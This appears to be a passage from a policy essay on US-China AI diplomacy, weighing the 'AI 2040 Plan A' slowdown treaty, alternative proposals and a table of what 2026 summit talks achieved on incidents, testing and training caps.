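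*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that rapid progress could produce AI that nobody can control. It favours a slowdown treaty over a complete and permanent halt, and would let research on aligning and controlling AI continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the text, describes a joint regulatory regime as the centre of the plan.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but sets out no procedures for making decisions. If American regulators judged a new training method safe and Chinese regulators did not, it would be unclear whose view counted. In online discussion of the plan, one reader objected that controls on large data centres would not stop researchers from publishing a method that needs far less compute. A defender replied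 that the plan also tries to slow such discoveries.

Kimmel thinks China may see the plan as a covert way to contain its rise. In the example above, both countries have a limit of 1 for a training cap. A trade cannot easily raise the result, because neither side wants the cap enough to make a concession for it.

However, how much a government will agree to can depend on what it believes about its rival. Bessent rejected a pause because he expected China to keep going, which leaves open what he would accept if China also stopped and inspectors could prove it. If both governments would stop on that condition, they would agree to more than their public statements suggest, and the obstacle is verification. Better inspection would not help if either government would keep going regardless.

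Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He reasons that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones. His approach needs no Chinese consent at the start. It would give Beijing evidence that Washington was serious, but Washington would have to risk some of its lead before getting anything in return.

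Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could continue safely, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Neither government has endorsed anything like this.

### The expectation against the events of 2026

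Any agreement can look like a lowest common denominator if one infers each side's limits from what it signed. A fair test has to use each side's positions from before the meeting. The Chinese government has published few, so the table below relies partly on Chinese experts.

| Issue | Earlier positions | Lowest common denominator | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Both governments accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 | A general principle | Bessent announced a principle, with no written text |
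| AI incidents | Washington proposed notification, and Chinese experts supported it | A way to send warnings | A channel on paper |
| Testing | Bessent expected an exchange, and Chinese experts favoured one | An exchange of general methods | No public sign of an exchange |
| World body | Xi for, Trump against | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap on training | Neither government in favour | Nothing | Nothing |

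The Shenzhen pledge fits the prediction closely. The incident channel contradicts the narrow version, which expects agreement only on extreme military harms, because Bessent's examples for the channel were not military. But it is consistent with the wider version, since giving a warning doesn't restrict either government. The wider version would be wrong if one government accepted something it disliked in return for something it wanted more, but there is no public evidence of such a trade in the AI talks.

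The Center for American Progress's list for September shows a similar pattern. The Center asked for an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public, and a presidential statement on loss of control. At the summit, the governments agreed on the outline of an emergency line. They also planned another exchange, but did not publicly say it would cover slowing development, and neither defined a genuine security threat.

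So far, the two countries have achieved less on testing than the minimum of what each side's officials or experts said they wanted. Asia Society's explanation is that neither government has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, understands industrial policy and can coordinate diplomacy. On this view, which has little to do with rivalry, a treasury secretary and a vice premier can agree to exchange testing methods but have nobody ready to carry out the exchange.

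The sceptics Kimmel describes offer the less charitable explanation that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue gives them something to put in a summit statement and makes them look responsible. If Washington and Beijing appoint testers with the authority to exchange methods and the testers begin doing so, the missing institutions were probably the main problem. The sceptics will have the better case if the testers meet but bring nothing to exchange.
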